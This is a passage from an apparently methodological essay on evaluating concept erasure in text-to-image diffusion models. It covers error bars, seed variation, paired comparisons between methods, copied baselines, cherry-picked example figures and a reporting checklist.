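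The supplement to *Six-CD* doesn't specify what the bootstrap resamples, but the test probably used one image for each prompt in a subset of the benchmark. ESD's residual rate for nudity is 11.95%, with a deviation of 1.07 points. The usual binomial formula gives that deviation for about 920 independent images, and the results for other methods imply almost the same number. For harmful content, the figure is about 595. These are close to 60% of the benchmark's 1,539 nudity prompts and 991 harm prompts. If the test did use one image per prompt, the error bars cover differences between prompts as well as seeds, which makes them more useful than HUB's for predicting results on new prompts.

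The printed deviations work less well for objects. The same calculation gives about 373 images, but they cover only ten objects. Images of the same object tend to succeed or fail together, so the printed deviation probably understates the uncertainty of a claim about objects in general.

*Six-CD* also reports a count of zero, for which a bootstrap can't estimate the uncertainty. MACE has a residual rate of 0.0000 ± 0.0000 for copyrighted characters, but with about 373 independent images the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%. In the same table, the deviation of 0.0012 for the base model on celebrities is probably missing a digit, since the binomial formula gives about 0.0122.

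*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* doesn't make clear whether a "run" means new seeds, new prompts or a new erasure. UCE's residual rate is 4.4% with a deviation of 1.1 points, which is plausible for any of these. Its average CLIP score is 22.4 with a deviation of 5.2. The base model's images average about 30, so if that deviation were between runs, UCE's average would typically vary by about two-thirds of the gap between the erased and base models. This is harder to believe, and the CLIP deviations more likely describe the spread among individual images or concepts. Readers can't safely use either deviation without a definition.

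None of the three includes the detector's own errors, which recur in every run. HUB checked its detector on images with known content. With one of the two vision-language models tested, the detector recognised 82.5% of art styles and wrongly reported a style in 4.7% of other images. At that error rate, a model with a style perfectly erased would still score about 5%, however many seeds or prompts were used. A tester can estimate the detector's errors by labelling a random sample of the erased model's images by hand, preferably without seeing the detector's labels.

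### Running the erasure again

Most erasure methods that train the model use random numbers during training, so a second run with the same settings gives a slightly different model. Measuring the size of this difference requires erasing the same concept more than once, however many images each model generates.

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, studied the related problem of evaluating machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Their main experiments used ResNet-18, a small network that sorts images into classes. They trained it from scratch 75 times with different training seeds, then applied each unlearning method ten times to every trained network, with a new unlearning seed each time. They repeated this for three unlearning tasks with five classes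 to forget in each.

Their analysis divides the variance between the two kinds of seed, just as the formula for image tests divides it between prompts and image seeds. Repeating the unlearning on a single network therefore can't remove the variation between networks.

The table shows how much the accuracy on the forgotten class varied, in percentage points. The figures are square roots of the average variances in the paper. In the first task the network forgets a whole class, and in the second it forgets part of one, such as one kind of vehicle:

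| Method | Whole class, training seed | Whole class, unlearning seed | Part of a class, training seed | Part of a class, unlearning seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Random Labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| SSD, corrected | 21.3 | 0 | 17.2 | 0 |

When UNSIR is used to unlearn a whole class, ten unlearning runs on one network would give an average with a standard error of about 6.4 points. One run on each of ten networks would reduce the error to about 2.5 points. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that a 95% interval two points wide would take an average of 184 trained networks for UNSIR, with three unlearning runs on each, and 12 networks for Bad Teacher, with four runs on each. The number needed varies widely between classes.

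SSD dampens the weights that matter most for the forgotten data. It should give the same result every time on a given network, but in the original code the result depended on how the data was shuffled. Lanyon and colleagues fixed this but did not retune the method's settings, which may explain part of its very large spread between networks. For Random Labels on part of a class, the unlearning seed contributes far more to the variation than the training seed does. Smaller experiments on search ranking (ten training seeds) and a language model (five) also showed considerable variation.

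The advice about training seeds only partly applies to image generators. Nobody trains Stable Diffusion 75 times to test an erasure method, and most researchers edit the same published copy of version 1.4. If the claim is only about erasing dogs from that model, there is no variation between base models to average out. If the claim is that a method works on image generators in general, two or three base models are a very small sample.

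The unlearning seed corresponds directly to the randomness in an erasure run. Changing the seed moved results by up to 6.6 points in the classifier experiments, though the effect could be much larger or smaller for generators. The 8-point gap between the two listings of GEM's weaker setting on the "Basic" templates may be an example of this effect in image generation. UCE's calculation involves no training, so repeating it with the same inputs gives essentially the same model.

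One erasure run is enough for a claim about a particular set of published weights, because users will download exactly that model. For a claim about a method whose training involves randomness, the tester should repeat the erasure with at least three seeds, preferably five, and test every resulting model on the same prompts.

Suppose three runs give residual rates of 8%, 11% and 14%. Their standard deviation is 3 points, and a 95% interval for the method's average runs from about 4% to 18%. The interval is this wide because three runs allow only a rough estimate of the spread. With five runs and the same standard deviation, the margin shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7. Both calculations treat the prompts as fixed.

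### Comparing two methods

To compare two erasure methods, the tester should run both erased models on the same prompt-seed pairs, with the same sampler, steps and guidance scale, and check the images with the same detector. The results can then be compared pair by pair. If each method gets its own prompts and seeds, one method may get an easier set.

Suppose methods A and B each produce one image for the same 200 prompts. A's images show the target concept 30 times and B's 20 times, for residual rates of 15% and 10%. The pairs divide like this:

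| | B shows the concept | B doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| A shows the concept | 16 | 14 |
| A doesn't show it | 4 | 166 |

A formula for two separate samples gives a difference of 5 points with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 11.5, which leaves open which method is better. But 16 of the failures happened on the same prompts for both methods and have no bearing on the difference. Only the 14 prompts where A alone failed and the 4 where B alone failed matter. With *b* = 14, *c* = 4 and *n* = 200, the standard error of the difference is

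$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n^2}-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n^3}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

The paired interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points, so B probably has the lower rate on prompts of this kind. Pairing narrows the interval because the two methods tend to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, the paired interval would be about as wide as the unpaired one.

When each prompt has several seeds, the tester averages the differences for each prompt and then resamples whole prompts. For a claim about the methods in general, it makes more sense to calculate one difference per concept and measure how much those differences vary.

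Few readers can make a paired comparison from a published table, because they need the verdict for each image. Cai and colleagues report that the Q16 detector flags 5.2% of their method's images on I2P and 5.7% of TRCE's. If each of the 4,703 prompts contributed one image, the unpaired interval for this difference would run from about −0.4 to 1.4 points. A paired interval might be narrow enough to show which method produces fewer flagged images. Readers could calculate it from a file listing the prompt, seed, model and verdict for every image.

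#### Baselines copied from other papers

Pairing is impossible when authors copy a competitor's score from an earlier paper. In the same table, Cai and colleagues copy the rows for ESD, SLD and a third method, RECE, from TRCE. The table omits the base rate from TRCE's test, so a reader can calculate a relative residual for those rows only by assuming that both tests would have given the same base rate.

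Copying also makes mistakes hard to notice. In the SLD row, the overall rate is 35.6%, but six of the seven category rates lie between 16% and 23%, and the seventh is 41.1%. The overall rate could be that high only if most of the prompts belonged to the seventh category. The table lists the same 35.6% for the unedited model, so somebody may have copied the wrong cell.

Lu and colleagues ran most of their nudity baselines themselves but copied the row for one method, Selective Amnesia, from an earlier test. That row lists no exposed male breasts, while every other row lists between 8 and 67. The method may have removed them, or the earlier test may have used different detector settings. Totals differ between papers even for the unedited model. On the same 4,703 prompts, Lu and colleagues report a total of 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Gandikota and colleagues reported 796.

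Authors who can't rerun a baseline because its code isn't public can still usefully report its published score if they put it in a separate part of the table, give its original settings and base rate, and don't rank it against their own results.

#### Equal effort for every method

Rerunning a baseline badly can be as misleading as copying its published scores. Xiahou and colleagues tuned ConceptACP's two main settings separately for each concept, apparently on the same benchmark they used for their final scores. They reproduced the older methods from the official code, most of which was written for other base models. Part of ConceptACP's lead may therefore come from tuning.

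*Six-CD* treats methods more evenly. It uses each method's published settings where they exist and otherwise adjusts the learning rate and the amount of training. For some concepts it uses the official erased models of MACE and another method, which avoids the suspicion that a competitor trained them badly. In a fair comparison, each method gets a similar number of tuning attempts, on prompts that don't appear in the final test.

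### Choosing example images

Almost every erasure paper includes a figure with images from the base model and several erased models. These figures can be persuasive even when the erasure often fails.

Suppose the target concept still appears in half of an erased model's images. If the authors take the first image for each of six prompts, all six will be free of the concept only 1.6% of the time. If they generate five seeds for each prompt and pick the best, they can fill all six panels with clean images 83% of the time. For a residual rate *r* and *k* seeds per prompt, the chance is

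$$(1-r^k)^6$$

This assumes that every prompt has the same residual rate and that the images are independent. The table shows the effect of more choice:

| Residual rate | First image | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 0.006% | 9% | 93% |

Authors can make an erasure that fails four times in five look perfect by generating twenty images, which takes a few minutes, and showing only the four or so in which it worked. If they also choose the prompts, they need fewer seeds.

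#### What a shared seed prevents

Many figures use one row per prompt and one column per model, with the same seed across the row. Sharing the seed prevents authors from picking the best seed for their own method and the worst for a competitor's. It also helps readers see what each edit changed, since a gentle edit usually keeps the composition of the base model's image.

The authors can still choose which rows to print. Suppose two methods both have a residual rate of 30% and fail independently. In 21% of rows, the first method's image will be clean and the second's will show the concept. Among 50 candidate rows, about ten should fit this pattern and about ten more should show the reverse. That is more than enough for a figure in which either method always works and the other always fails.

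#### What authors disclose

Xiahou and colleagues say in their appendix that they picked four images at random for each concept in one of their figures. In the main text, they say the examples in that figure were "selected under a trade-off between FSR and FID", that is, between successful erasure and image quality. These statements conflict if both describe how individual images were chosen. They are compatible if the researchers used the trade-off to choose the strength of the edit, then picked at random from the images it produced.

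Xiahou and colleagues write that the parachute shape is gone from their four example images and only some fabric remains. Yet their detector found parachutes in about 54% of ConceptACP's images, and at that rate four random images would all be free of parachutes only about 4% of the time. The detector may count the leftover fabric as a parachute, which would make the residual rate too high, or the four images may be unusually good. Printing the detector's result under each image would show which explanation is right.

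Weng and colleagues show an example for each of their ten classes in one figure, so they couldn't leave out a difficult class. Their main text doesn't explain how they picked the image within each class. Lu and colleagues don't describe a random selection either, but they give a reason for one choice. After erasing 100 celebrities, including Bill Clinton, they show Bill Murray, whom the model should still be able to draw. They chose him because he shares a first name with Clinton, which makes him a hard case.

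A chosen image can be useful because a random sample might never include the case that best explains how a method works or goes wrong. For example, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* has a figure of churches that came back after the authors added noise, although two other attacks had failed. One genuine image is enough to show that this can happen, and how the authors found it hardly matters. However, chosen images are not evidence of how *often* something happens.

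Xiahou and colleagues avoid printing explicit images, as most researchers would. But when the erased concept is nudity, explicit images are the failures, so leaving them all out would make the printed examples mostly successes. Covering the explicit parts lets these images stay in the figure.

#### A rule for unselected grids

A paper can include chosen examples and still give readers a fair impression, as long as it also has an unselected grid:

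1. Before generating any test images, fix the prompts for the grid. They could be the first six on the published list, if its order is random, or six drawn with a published random number.

2. Use the first test seed for each prompt. Put the base model in the first column and the erased models beside it, all with the same settings.

3. Print every panel, including failures and broken images. Cover explicit content with a grey box, and print the detector's verdict underneath.

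4. State the rule in the caption, along with each model's residual rate over the whole test.

5. Put chosen examples in a separate figure. Explain why they are there and how many images the authors looked through to find them.

The caption needs to include the residual rate because a small grid of images is a poor measure of it, even when the images aren't hand-picked. With a residual rate of 10%, six independent images will all be free of the erased concept 53% of the time, and 24 images will all be free of it 8% of the time.

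### A reporting checklist

The example entries describe an invented test of two published models from which methods A and B have erased dogs. The counts come from the paired comparison above.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | B's model draws dogs less often than A's when a prompt describes a dog without naming it |
| Models | Stable Diffusion 1.4, with links to the exact base weights and both sets of erased weights |
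| Erasure | One run per method, so the claim covers these two models only; training prompts, settings and amount of tuning published |
| Prompts | 200 descriptions by a language model, read by two people; 90 others dropped because the base model rarely drew a dog from them; full list published |
| Seeds | One new seed per prompt, shared by all three models and not used for screening |
| Sampling | DDIM at η = 0, 50 steps, guidance scale 7.5; separate results for scales of 3 and 12 and for DDIM at η = 1 |
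| Detector | Name, version and threshold; error rates on 100 hand-labelled images from each model |
| Counts | Base model 180 of 200 (90%); A 30 of 200 (15%); B 20 of 200 (10%); relative residuals 17% and 11% |
| Error bars | 95% Wilson interval for B from 7% to 15%; covers new prompts of this kind and new seeds, but not another erasure run, another concept or detector errors |
| Comparison | A minus B: 5 points, paired 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.1; no copied scores |
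| Other content | How often each model still draws cats, wolves and unrelated objects, compared with the base model |
| Raw results | One line per image with the prompt, seed, model and detector's verdict |
| Example images | First six prompts on the randomly ordered list, every panel printed; chosen examples in a separate figure |
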